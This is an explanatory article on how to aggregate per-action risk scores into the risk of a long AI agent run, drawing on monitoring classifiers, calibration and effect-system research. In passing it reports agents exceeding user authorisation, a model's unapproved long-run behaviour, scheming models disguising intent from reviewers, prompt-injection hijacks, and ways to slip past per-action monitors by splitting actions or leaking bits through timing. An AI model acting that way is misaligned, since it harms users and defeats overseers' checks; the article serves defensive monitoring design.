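# How to combine the risk of single actions into the risk of a long AI agent run

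## Why the risk of a run differs from the risk of its steps

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it act outside the conversation, for example by running code, editing files, querying a database or sending an email. One task may take hundreds of actions. Most safeguards score each action separately, so somebody has to work out the risk of the whole run from those scores. Different ways of combining the scores give very different answers, and the right method depends on the kind of harm at stake.

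OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a case in which checking each step was not enough. The company had built an internal model to work on its own for very long periods, and during limited internal use staff saw unwanted behaviour that the existing tests had not caught. OpenAI concluded that each step of a long run can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome that nobody would have approved. It paused the deployment, built new tests from the incidents, and trained the model to remember instructions over long runs. Before restoring limited access, it also added trajectory-level monitoring, which follows the whole run and can pause it until the user has looked at it.

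OpenAI also replayed a small set of the earlier situations under the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. But it didn't publish a catch rate, and replaying known incidents is an easy test for a monitor introduced after them. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing at thezvi, praised the pause and the candour but objected that the fix mostly catches the model's attempts without removing its motive for making them. That is a fair objection to relying on monitoring alone, but a developer who accepts it still needs some way to judge a run.

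### Actions, trajectories and the per-action check

An action is one thing the agent does to its environment, usually one tool call. The environment returns a result, and the agent chooses its next action based on that result. A trajectory is the full sequence of actions and results in one run. *AgentDoG2* (2026), a paper on guard models from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, writes a trajectory as the user's request followed by pairs (a₁, o₁), (a₂, o₂), … (aₙ, oₙ), where each a is an action and each o is the resulting observation. A step-level guard receives the request, the history so far and the proposed action, and must assess the action before it runs, without its result. A trajectory-level guard receives the sequence, including the results.

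Checks on individual actions are now in everyday use. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a classifier that checks each of the coding agent's tool calls and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic compared the classifier with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission prompts. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier stopped 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

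This is good evidence for using automatic checks instead of tired humans. But the study planted a single, obviously dangerous command, so it provides little evidence about runs in which no single command is obviously dangerous.

Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *TRACE* that current guards are weakest on such runs. Most guards check the current turn or a short window around it, but the evidence in a long trajectory may be in a few steps among many harmless ones, may appear long after its cause, or may exist only in the combination of several steps. Risk measurements have the same limitation. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), researchers had a model rate the risk of 998,481 tool calls on a scale from 1 to 10. The company could not reliably link its customers' requests into sessions, so the researchers had to rate each call in isolation and could not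 reconstruct how the calls fitted together. They found that most actions were low-risk, but this doesn't show how risky the runs were.

Agent runs often contain many actions. According to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), each prompt from a Claude Code user set off about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. A typical session had about four such rounds, or roughly forty actions. Those data end in April 2026, before auto mode became the default. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that the agent works nine times longer between interruptions in this mode. Older safety benchmarks test much shorter runs. The older trajectory benchmarks that *AgentDoG2* surveys average between 1.5 and 7 tool calls per run, compared with 49 in the benchmark the paper introduces.

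### Three rules and one small run

Suppose for now that a safeguard scores each action by the probability that the action causes harm (a score could also measure severity, or how suspicious the action looks). An aggregation rule is a function that combines the scores p₁, p₂, …, pₙ into one number for the whole run. Three rules cover most cases.

- **Maximum rule:** the largest of p₁, p₂, … pₙ. The trajectory scores as high as its worst action.
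- **Additive rule:** p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ.
- **Probabilistic rule:** 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). Each factor is the chance that one action passes without harm. If the actions are independent, the product is the chance that all of them do, and what remains is the chance of at least one harm.

For a run of ten actions, each with a 2% chance of harm, the maximum rule gives a risk of 0.02, the additive rule 0.20, and the probabilistic rule 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.183.

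All three figures are calculated correctly. The first, 0.02, is the risk of the riskiest action. The sum, 0.20, is the expected number of harms per run, or twenty over a hundred such runs. If the actions cause harm independently, 0.183 is the chance that a run contains at least one harm. The sum is higher because it counts a run twice if two of its actions cause harm. The run has 45 pairs of actions, each with a 0.0004 chance that both cause harm, and subtracting 45 × 0.0004 from 0.20 leaves 0.182. A small correction for triples of actions brings the result to 0.183.

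*ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) proves that this ordering holds in general, with the probabilistic score, which it calls "noisy-or", never below the maximum or above the sum. The gaps between the three scores depend on how the risk is spread across actions. If one action carries a 20% chance of harm and the other nine carry none, all three rules give 0.20. The choice of rule matters when many actions each carry a small risk.

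The choice of rule also matters less when the scores are yes-or-no labels. *AgentDoG2* labels a trajectory unsafe if any step is unsafe, which is the maximum rule applied to zeros and ones. The probabilistic rule would always give the same label, and the additive rule would count the unsafe steps.

Harms differ in size as well as likelihood. *CASEL* (2026), a method for deciding when an agent should act directly and when it should check first, multiplies each action's probability of failure by the consequence if it fails. Adding these products gives the expected loss of the whole run, whether or not the actions are independent. The additive rule is therefore more reliable than it may seem, provided the aim is to estimate expected loss.

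### What the number is for

Developers use a run's risk score to decide when to stop the run, to choose which runs a person should look at, or to report how risky a system is. A rule for combining step risks may work well for one of these purposes and badly for another.

To stop a run before it ends, the safeguard has to update the combined score after every action. Opoku and Banahene set a threshold on this score, above which the agent abstains, looks for better evidence, switches to a safer tool or hands over to a person. Claude Code has a cruder limit and goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. The count of twenty is the additive rule with each action scored 0 or 1, though Anthropic presents the limit as a way out when the agent cannot make progress, so it was probably never meant to measure risk. Whether a run ever exceeds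 a limit depends on the rule used to combine the scores. With a limit of 0.10, both the additive and the probabilistic rule stop the ten-action run at its sixth action, while the maximum rule would let it finish at any length.

To sort runs for review, a risk score only has to put them in the right order. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system that begins with probes of the model's internal activations and a model-based reviewer, followed by automated investigation and then a human response. People cannot read everything, so the earlier layers have to send them the right runs. The rules can disagree about which runs those are. If a second run has one action with a 10% chance of harm and no risk in the rest, the maximum rule ranks it above the ten-action run, at 0.10 against 0.02, while the other two rules rank the ten-action run first. A reviewer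 looking for one flagrant act would want the maximum rule's order, but a reviewer worried about slow leakage would not.

Reporting is the most demanding use of a risk figure, because people who never see the runs have to understand it. A 2% rate of harm per action and an 18.3% rate per run can describe the same system, and a reader who sees only the first will underestimate the risk of a run. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends publishing both where violations occur among the steps and how often an episode contains any violation, because an agent can look safe on average and still produce rare, catastrophic chains of actions. Anthropic reported its comparison of approval modes by session. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those under manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4%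 under auto mode. Because these sessions were flagged, neither figure is a rate for ordinary use.

### Why length widens the gap

Keep the risk of each action at 2% and let the run grow.

| Actions | Maximum | Additive | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.020 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.183 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.636 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 2.00 | 0.867 |
| 200 | 0.02 | 4.00 | 0.982 |

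Each further action at 2% leaves the maximum unchanged, because it is no riskier than the worst action so far, and raises the sum by 0.02. The probabilistic score rises by almost as much at first and then flattens, because an action can only cause the first harm in a run that has had none. Few such runs remain by the hundredth action, which adds less than 0.003. The maximum therefore differs from the other two scores from the second action onwards, while the sum and the probabilistic score differ substantially only once the sum gets close to 1. Above 1, the sum can't be a probability, but it is still a valid expected number of harms.

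The probabilistic column assumes that steps are independent, but in real agents they are not. Even without independence, the risk of a run grows with its length if the risk at each step never falls below a fixed positive minimum. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that has n occasions on which it could break a safety constraint. If the chance of a violation is at least ε on each occasion, whatever has happened so far in a run without violations, then the chance of at least one violation is at least 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. Without such a minimum, the total risk can stay low. For example, if the risk started at 2% and halved with every safe action, the total could never pass 4%, however long the run.

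Whether per-action risk falls or rises during a run is an empirical question, and Shen and colleagues have some evidence that it can rise. They gave agents a safety constraint early on, continued with harmless conversation, and then had them resume the task without a reminder of the constraint. GPT-5.5 completed the task unsafely in 12.4% of cases after a long history and in 1.0% after a short one. Assuming a constant 2% risk per action may therefore underestimate the risk of a long run.

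Some safety measures deliberately adjust for the length of a run. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) checked robot policies in simulation against rules such as keeping a stable grip until release. Raw counts of violations depend on how often a rule applies, so the paper divides violations by the number of occasions on which it does. This rate allows a fair comparison of policies, but it isn't enough on its own to determine the risk of a whole run. If a robot breaks a rule on 2% of occasions, it gets the same score on a task with five occasions as on one with fifty. But if the occasions are independent, the chance of at least one violation is about 10% on the first task and 64% on the second. *SafeManip* also reports episode-level measures.

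### When the scores themselves fall short

Scoring each action separately can also miss risk that comes from the combination of actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) distinguishes local violations from cumulative ones, which a monitor can recognise only by relating the proposed action to earlier events. In an example from *G-CARB* (2026), part of a private certificate leaks in three steps. The agent opens the certificate, writes one of its fields into a note, and some time afterwards sends that note to an outsider by email. Each action may look harmless in isolation. If a safeguard scores all three at zero, their maximum, their sum and the probabilistic score are all zero. To detect the risk, either the scorer has to take the history into account, or the combining rule has to use more information than a list of scores.

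The first step is to settle what the score for a single action means, since no rule for combining scores can make up for an undefined one. The next is to choose whether to take the worst action's score, add the scores up or combine the actions' probabilities. Harm that arises from the order and combination of actions needs separate treatment, as does suspicion that builds over a run. Whoever picks the rule should then check whether an agent could lower its combined score by splitting one risky action into several smaller ones with the same total effect. After that, they should test the rule against what happened in past runs. Only then does it make sense to set a limit and decide when the running total resets to zero.

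## Scoring a single action

A safeguard may score an action, such as deleting a table from a customer database, by its severity, its probability of harm, its expected loss, or how suspicious it looks. Any of these scores can be a number from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 10, so they are easy to confuse, but the same arithmetic isn't valid for all of them.

| Kind of score | Example for the deletion | How to combine it over a run |
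|---|---|---|
| Severity grade | High | Take the maximum |
| Probability of harm | 2% | Use the probabilistic rule, or add to get the expected number of harms |
| Expected or residual loss | $1,000 | Add |
| Suspicion score | Three times as likely from a hijacked agent as from an honest one | Add as log-odds |

Severity grades have an order but no fixed distances between them, so high is worse than medium by an unspecified amount. They can be combined with the maximum rule, which needs only the order, but not with sums or averages.

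A 2% probability of harm from a deletion means that two in a hundred such deletions cause harm. The probability leaves out the size of the harm, so a 2% chance of losing a scratch file gets the same score as a 2% chance of losing the database. Expected loss multiplies the probability by the size of the harm, so a 2% chance of a harm that would cost $50,000 is an expected loss of $1,000. If a backup would undo the damage nine times out of ten, the residual loss, which is the expected loss after safeguards, is $100. Losses can be added only if every score uses the same unit.

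A suspicion score is evidence about the agent, and it can be high when the harm is low. An agent that searches configuration files for spare passwords may damage nothing and still give good reason to worry. A deletion that the user asked for is destructive but not suspicious. Checks built to prevent harm are therefore a poor substitute for a suspicion score. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe the reviewer that OpenAI built for its coding agent Codex. They warn against relying on it to stop a scheming model, because a model that hides its intent can make a request that looks benign.

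### Why grades don't add

Take two runs of three actions each. Run A has three medium actions, and run B has one high and two low.

| Numbers for low, medium, high | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 | 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 |
| 1, 10, 100 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | 100 + 1 + 1 = 102 |

Run A looks worse with one set of numbers and run B with the other. Both sets preserve the order of the grades, so the grades give no reason to prefer either set. Averaging gives the same conflicting rankings because the runs are equally long. The maximum rule ranks run B as worse with both sets.

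A team might have a reason to score an action rated "high" at ten times one rated "medium", such as repairs that cost ten times as much. The scores are then estimates of loss, and the team needs evidence for them.

Some scales combine likelihood and severity in a single score. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rate agents' actions on both at once, from 0 to 3, with 3 the safest. A middle score could mean that minor harm was likely or that severe harm was possible but unlikely, and no later calculation can separate the two. The researchers avoided this problem by counting only a 3 as a pass.

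Anthropic also used grades sensibly when it compared flagged Claude Code sessions. A model graded harm from 0 to 10, where 0 was a fully reversible action in the local workspace, 7 was damage such as deleting rows from a production database, and 10 was irreversible harm to the whole company. A separate scale recorded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Anthropic then compared the share of sessions that reached 7 or more, which depends only on the order of the grades. Auto mode did better than manual approval at every severity level tested, so the result doesn't depend on choosing 7 as the cutoff.

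### Grades from a rubric

Many safeguards get their grades by giving a language model a rubric. Yang (2026), in *AgentTrust*, describes a system that checks each tool call against 170 hand-written rules and can pass ambiguous cases to a model. The model grades the action on five dimensions:

- data exposure
- system impact
- credential risk
- scope creep, meaning how far the action goes beyond the task
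- reversibility

The first four grades run from none to critical, and the fifth, reversibility, runs from easy to impossible. The model also returns an overall risk level, a verdict and a confidence. The prompt gives no formula for combining the five grades into the overall level, so that step depends on the model's judgement. AgentTrust then keeps the more severe of the model's result and the rules' result, which is the right way to combine grades.

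Using only its rules, AgentTrust reached the correct verdict on 95.0% of 300 test scenarios but the correct risk level on only 73.7%. Yang inspected 73 of the wrong levels and found that about 35 lay on the boundary between high and critical, which is subjective even for people. Such errors rarely affect the verdict, because AgentTrust normally blocks actions at both levels. But they would greatly distort a sum of risk scores in which high counts as 100 and critical as 1,000.

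When a model gave a second opinion on every action the rules had not blocked, the share of dangerous actions missed fell from 5.4% to 0.8%, but the share of safe actions wrongly flagged rose from 2.3% to 9.0%. Because the more severe of the two verdicts was kept, the second opinion could not have increased misses or reduced false flags. Yang wrote both the rules and the labels, so the true error rates are probably higher.

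AgentTrust assigns a confidence value of 0.97 if it detects a known chain of attack steps, 0.95 or 0.80 for weaker evidence, and 0.60 if it finds nothing wrong. Yang chose these constants only to rank evidence by strength, and they are not probabilities. An engineer who read 0.60 as a 40% chance of harm would calculate a 99.4% risk (1 − 0.6¹⁰) for ten actions in which the system found nothing wrong.

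### Auto mode in Claude Code

Claude Code's auto mode checks single actions, is widely deployed, and has published error rates. It launched on 24 March 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*). Anthropic's *Permission modes* now lists it as the default starting mode for interactive terminal and code-editor sessions on every plan, but warns that it does not guarantee safety.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how a classifier decides which actions to block. File reads and edits inside the project folder skip the classifier. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to a fast filter that answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model checks it again and reasons before deciding. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't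 persuade the classifier to allow an action, and removes tool outputs because an attacker's instructions would arrive there.

Anthropic's launch figures cover three sets of actions:

| | Real tool calls wrongly blocked (10,000) | Real overeager actions missed (52) | Synthetic data leaks missed (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

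An overeager action is an attempt to help that goes beyond what the user authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. The 17% miss rate is about nine misses in 52, so sampling error alone means the true rate could be roughly 9% to 30%.

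Even a small false-block rate per action becomes noticeable over a session. For example, a rate of 0.4% gives a 15% chance of at least one false block in a session of forty actions if the errors are independent. The chance is lower if false blocks cluster in a few sessions. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto contain a block, but that figure includes correct blocks, and Anthropic doesn't give the length of the sessions.

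The miss rate can't go directly into the probabilistic rule, because it is the chance that the classifier approves an action given that the action is dangerous. The rule requires the chance that an action is both dangerous and approved, which also depends on how often the agent proposes dangerous actions. If one proposal in a thousand is dangerous and the classifier misses 17% of those, a run of 200 actions has about a 3% chance of letting at least one through. If one in a hundred is dangerous, the chance is about 29%. Anthropic's figures don't include this base rate, so we can't calculate the risk of a run from them.

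In the August 2026 comparison with 1,053 paid testers, the classifier stopped 800 dangerous commands that a tester approved, while testers stopped only six that the classifier allowed. Adding those testers as a second check would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepted that auto mode is better than constant approval prompts, but he noted that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through and asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results.

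Claude Code ends the process when a session with no user to ask reaches three blocks in a row or twenty in total. This limit helps when an agent is stuck, but Anthropic also describes it as a backstop against a compromised or overeager agent that keeps pushing towards something the user wouldn't want. The count is therefore a crude suspicion score. Codex has a similar limit, which OpenAI's *Auto-review* gives as three denials in a row or ten within the last fifty reviews.

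### What the checker can see

A newer test found far higher miss rates. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran three coding agents on software operations tasks and recorded which actions their built-in checkers approved. Claude Code's checker missed 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions, Codex's missed 78 of 84, and Qwen Code's missed 28 of 35.

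The benchmark's requests are deliberately vague. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose, and the answer key permits deleting only the user's own. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the earlier tool outputs. When the researchers added the missing rules to the requests, the miss rates on the same actions fell to 8% for Claude Code, 20% for Qwen Code and 20–26% for Codex. Wrongful blocks also fell. Switching to a stronger model did not bring a similar improvement.

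These figures don't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the actions and labels are different. But they show that an error rate depends on both the checker and the information it receives. The figures are also somewhat noisy. The Claude Code checker judged the same 24 actions three times and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them.

Codex's checker gives each action one rating for risk and another for how clearly the user authorised it. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that the checker can approve a low-risk action, or a high-risk one with enough authorisation. In one run with the rules spelled out, Yang and colleagues found 76 out-of-scope actions that the checker had rated low on authorisation. It blocked all 46 that it also rated high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 it rated medium-risk, mostly because it judged the effects small or reversible. That may be a reasonable way to limit damage,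 but it means an approval isn't evidence that the user permitted the action. Anyone who wants to count unauthorised steps later should keep the two ratings separate.

The text of a command may also not reveal what it does. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard clean-up command that deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another, because the command runs instructions stored in a project file. The paper's system, Caper, runs each command in a sandbox, reports the effects to a language model, and rolls them back if the model rejects them. On tasks with the harm hidden inside a tool, 7.8% of Caper's runs ended in harm, compared with at least 35.3% for each of six existing systems. Caper blocked 1.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. The sandbox has no network access, because a rollback can't recall data already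 sent.

### Calibration

A probability score is calibrated if, among actions scored at 1%, one in a hundred causes harm. A calibrated score can still fail to separate harmful actions from safe ones. For example, if one action in a hundred causes harm, a scorer that gives every action 1% is perfectly calibrated but can't rank them. A scorer can also rank actions well but give probabilities that are ten times too high. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found a mismatch of this kind in the guard model Qwen3Guard, which ranked among the strongest classifiers but had less reliable confidence than decisions.

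The usual measure is expected calibration error, which *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) defines by sorting predictions into bins according to their stated confidence. For risk scores, the calculation is

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |observed rate of harm in bin b − average stated probability in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and n is the total. An error of 0.02 means that the stated probabilities are off by two percentage points on average.

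A calibration error of two percentage points per action is large for a long run. Suppose a scorer gives every action a 0.1% chance of harm and the true figure is 1%. Its calibration error is only 0.009, which would look excellent in most evaluations. But over 100 independent actions, the scorer predicts a 9.5% chance of at least one harm, while the true chance is 63%. The expected number of harms is 1 rather than the predicted 0.1, because the error of 0.009 adds up over 100 actions. When risks are this small, the ratio between the stated and true probabilities matters more than the difference.

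Overestimating an action's risk also causes problems. In robot planning, according to *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026), underestimating risk leads to broken safety limits, while overestimating it can make the robot freeze.

Developers can often correct a scorer after training. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve that converts raw scores into observed rates of harm. It cut the calibration error of *NEXUS* (2026), a safeguard that scores agents' plans, by a factor of about 6.5. If the curve always rises, the order of the scores stays the same, so AUROC, which measures only ranking, doesn't change, as *LProp* (2026) notes. A good AUROC for single actions is therefore no evidence that their probabilities are right. But the order of whole runs can change, because the rescaled scores may add up differently, as the grades did under 1, 2, 3 and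 1, 10, 100.

A risk score between 0 and 1 may not be intended as a probability. *CORA* (2026), a safeguard for agents that operate phone apps, trains a small risk scorer because written explanations can be poorly calibrated. Unsafe actions are rare, so the training gives them extra weight, which tends to push the scores above the true rates. CORA can still use these scores because it only needs them to rise with risk, and it sets its threshold separately on calibration data. However, multiplying the raw scores together would give a misleading answer.

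Language models sometimes give accurate probabilities when asked. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), models estimated how often AI agents succeed on cybersecurity benchmarks, with calibration errors of 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points. But they estimated overall success rates rather than the risk of single actions, and they could see other results from the same benchmark. An error of two percentage points is small for a 30% success rate but twice the size of a 1% risk.

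Calibration also depends on how common unsafe actions are in the test data. Suppose a scorer is calibrated on a benchmark where half the actions are unsafe, and a developer then uses it on work where one in a thousand is. If safe and unsafe actions each look the same as they did in the benchmark, a score of 90% now corresponds to a true risk of about 0.9%. Safety benchmarks usually contain a far higher share of unsafe actions than ordinary work does, so developers need to correct the scorer's probabilities for this difference before combining them over a run.

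Checking small probabilities takes a lot of data. If 1,000 actions each have a true risk of 1%, we would expect ten harms, but anything from about four to sixteen would be unsurprising. Checking a risk of 0.1% with the same relative precision takes 10,000 actions. High scores are hard to check because once a safeguard blocks an action, nobody learns whether it would have caused harm. Running blocked commands in a sandbox, as Wu and colleagues do, would reveal some of those outcomes.

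## Taking the worst step: the maximum rule

The maximum rule gives a run the score of its worst action. Programming-language researchers have long used a more general form of this rule to describe what a program may do, and their work shows exactly what information the rule keeps and discards.

### How a compiler labels a program

A compiler translates source code into a form a computer can run. Many compilers also check types, which prevents errors such as dividing a number by text. An effect system adds another label to each piece of code, recording what the code may do besides return a value.

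The best-known example is Java's checked exceptions, according to *A Generic Approach to Flow-Sensitive Polymorphic Effects (Extended Version)* (Gordon, 2017). An exception is an error that interrupts a program, and each piece of Java code has a label listing the checked exceptions it may throw. The compiler builds these labels from the smallest parts upwards. If one line may throw a file error and the next a network error, their combined label is {file error, network error}. If the program chooses between two branches, the label includes the exceptions from both, because the compiler can't determine which branch will run.

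A function's code has no effect until the program calls it, so its effects count at the call. Similarly, an agent may write a script in one action and run it in another. In the auto mode of Anthropic's Claude Code, the classifier evaluates the script's contents when the agent tries to run it. The classifier also treats a chain of shell commands as a single action, so a harmless first command doesn't get the rest approved.

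The join, or least upper bound, written ⊔, combines two labels. If labels are ordered from low to high, a ⊔ b is the lowest label at least as high as both a and b. For sets of exceptions, the join is their union. On a ranked scale such as low, medium and high, it is the higher of the two grades, so joining the grades of all the actions in a run gives the maximum rule.

The join has three properties that matter for scoring a run:

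- a ⊔ b = b ⊔ a, so the order of the actions doesn't matter.
- a ⊔ a = a, so repeating an action doesn't matter.
- a ⊔ ⊥ = a, where ⊥ ("bottom") is the label for no effect, so harmless actions don't matter.

A safeguard that uses a join therefore has to store only one label, which can rise during a run but never fall. (Some effect systems do track order, but they need a further operation besides the join.)

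A set keeps more information than a grade. If an agent reads customer records and then sends an email, a set label contains both facts, while a grade might reduce them to "medium". *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) uses sets to check skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent can load. Each skill declares the capabilities it needs, such as reading files or contacting the network. A run's label is the set of all capabilities that appear in it, even in calls that the system refused, and the run passes if the skill declared them all.

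The join ignores the order and number of calls, so with ten declared capabilities, a run that passes can have only 1,024 different labels, however long it is. Another of Metere's methods examines sequences, which takes far more work. With ten capabilities, it has to cover about 214 million sequences for runs of just eight calls.

### Capability tracking in Scala 3

Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, apply this kind of labelling to AI agents. In their system, TACIT, the agent writes short programs in Scala 3 instead of calling tools directly, and the compiler checks each program before it runs. A capability is a value that gives access to something, such as a file or a network host. The type of each piece of code lists the capabilities it may use. Code that writes to a file f has the list {f}, and code that also uses a network connection n has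 {f, n}. Odersky and colleagues point out that this is essentially an effect system, with capabilities as the effects.

TACIT protects confidential data by keeping it in a container. The agent can process the contents only with functions whose capability list is empty. Such a function can count the words in a contract, but it can't save the count to a file or send it anywhere, and the result stays in the container. The user sees the real result on screen, while the agent sees a placeholder.

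Odersky and colleagues tested two models on 131 trials each. Of these, 120 used planted text to try to hijack an ordinary task, and in the other 11 the user asked for secrets directly or pretended to have authority to see them. Without the container, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11. With it, neither model leaked any, and they still completed 99.2% and 90.0% of the ordinary tasks, respectively.

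A perfect score on this benchmark is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers built it around the property that the compiler enforces. The logic of the type system is stronger evidence. Its core has machine-checked proofs, but nobody has yet extended them to the restricted version of Scala that TACIT uses for agents. The compiler also doesn't check external programs that the agent starts.

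Even if the guarantee holds completely, it covers which capabilities a program may use but not how often it uses them. A program that may contact one approved host has the same type whether it sends one request or ten thousand. Odersky and colleagues leave limits on the rate of use to future work.

One of their exclusions shows why the number of steps matters. A function with an empty capability list could run for longer when one bit of a secret is 1, and anyone timing the function would learn that bit. Leaking one bit is rarely serious, but an agent that did this once for each bit of a 256-bit encryption key would leak the whole key. Each of the 256 steps has an empty label, so their join is also empty.

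### The worst loss in a chain of agents

Effect systems use the join because they describe what code can do. *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions* (Shabadi and Alur, 2025) argues for the maximum as a measure of how badly things went. The paper considers jobs that several agents complete in sequence, with a choice of agents along the way. It represents these choices as an agent graph, in which each arrow is an agent and each path from start to finish is one way to do the job. Every agent on the path incurs a loss.

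Earlier work on risk in planning mostly adds up the losses along a path. Shabadi and Alur accept that adding is natural when losses are costs, such as money. But they argue that when a loss measures how far an agent violated a requirement for safety, fairness or privacy, the loss of a chain of agents should be the largest loss of any agent in it.

One of their examples is a drone that flies through two rooms under two different controllers. The loss is minus the shortest distance between the drone and an obstacle, so a closer pass gives a higher loss. Suppose the shortest distance is 3 metres in one room and 0.5 metres in the other. The losses are −3 and −0.5. Their maximum, −0.5, gives the closest approach of the whole flight, whereas their sum, −3.5, has no useful meaning.

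Their other example is less convincing. One agent looks up literacy rates and another writes a script to plot them, and each agent's loss is the amount of information it invents. Under the maximum rule, a chain in which both agents invent five facts scores the same as one in which only one agent does, even though it produces twice as many false facts. The maximum is right if the requirement limits each agent separately, but someone who cares about the accuracy of the finished chart would want the sum.

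Losses vary from one run to the next, so each path has a range of possible losses. Shabadi and Alur compare paths by their value-at-risk, which is the loss that a path exceeds only with a stated small probability α. Their conference slides, Shabadi and Alur, in *Risk-Aware Agent Compositions*, give the objective in one line:

ℓ* = min over paths p of VaR_α [ max over agents i in p of L_i ]

Here L_i is the loss of agent i. If α is 0.1, every agent's loss on the best path stays at or below ℓ* in at least 90% of runs. Value-at-risk doesn't measure how large the losses are in the remaining 10%. The method can also estimate conditional value-at-risk, which averages the losses in that worst 10%.

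The number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the graph, so checking each one may take too long. Shabadi and Alur's algorithm, BucketedVaR, avoids this by dividing α among the agents on a path. If agent i exceeds a given loss with probability α_i, the probability that at least one agent does so is at most the sum of the α_i, whether or not the agents' losses are independent (the union bound). The algorithm cuts α into small equal portions and works through the graph from the start. At each point, it keeps the path with the lowest estimated loss for each amount of α used so far.

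The algorithm therefore takes the maximum of the losses but adds the probabilities. The same distinction applies to an agent's single actions. The worst outcome may be the right measure of a finished run, but the highest probability predicted for any one action is not the right forecast of the run's risk. For example, ten independent actions that each have a 2% chance of causing a disastrous breach have about an 18% chance of causing at least one.

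The union bound makes the estimate only slightly too high if the losses are independent. With enough samples and small enough portions, the estimate at α = 0.1 lies between the 90th and 90.5th percentiles of the best path's losses. In general, it lies between the 1 − α and 1 − α + α²/2 quantiles.

Shabadi and Alur tested the algorithm on four simulated control tasks, in which the agents were controllers trained by trial and error. It chose the same path as an exhaustive search on all four, and its estimates of value-at-risk fell within three percentage points of the intended percentile. On a task with eight agents in a row, it gave one agent 23% of α and another none, whereas an equal split would have given each 12.5%.

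One of the tasks shows when to take the maximum. A player carries boxes between rooms on a battery that recharges whenever the player delivers a box, and the loss is the longest time spent carrying any one box. If several agents carry the same box in turn, Shabadi and Alur add their times together. They take the maximum only across boxes, because the recharge restores the battery after each delivery. Without the recharge, the battery drain would depend on the total carrying time. At α = 0.1, the algorithm estimated the loss as 176 time steps, compared with 175 from the exhaustive search, and 9.1% of fresh runs exceeded the estimate.

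The method also worked in an artificial test where losses were somewhat correlated, up to a level that Shabadi and Alur describe as 0.5. That figure is each loss's correlation with a shared factor, so the correlation between any two losses is only 0.25. With complete correlation, the estimate was poor, but it overstated the risk. For example, if ten agents always exceed a limit together, and do so 1% of the time, the true risk is 1% while the union bound gives 10%.

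None of these agents was a language model. A simulator can measure a drone's distance from a wall exactly, but Shabadi and Alur acknowledge that losses for language-model agents may have to come from a model judge or human labels, which can be expensive and noisy.

### One leak or a thousand

The maximum rule suits harms that get no worse when repeated. Once an agent has published the key that a company uses to sign its software, attackers can copy the key, so publishing it again adds almost no harm. Deleting the only copy of a file is similar. The property a ⊔ a = a describes such harms reasonably well.

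Many privacy harms don't have this property. If a hospital's policy is that no patient record leaves the building, one leaked record breaks it, and the maximum rule is enough to determine whether that happened. But leaking a thousand records harms a thousand people, and if each action sends one record, the maximum rule gives that leak the same score as a leak of one record. An agent can also lower its score by splitting one large export into many small ones.

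Designers of classified databases faced this difficulty long before AI agents. Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues, in *NCSC Technical Report* from the US National Computer Security Center, call it the aggregation problem, in which a collection of data can need a higher classification than any item in it. Their standard example is an intelligence agency's telephone book, which is classified even though each entry is unclassified. If an agent looked up every entry one at a time, the maximum rule would grade the run as unclassified.

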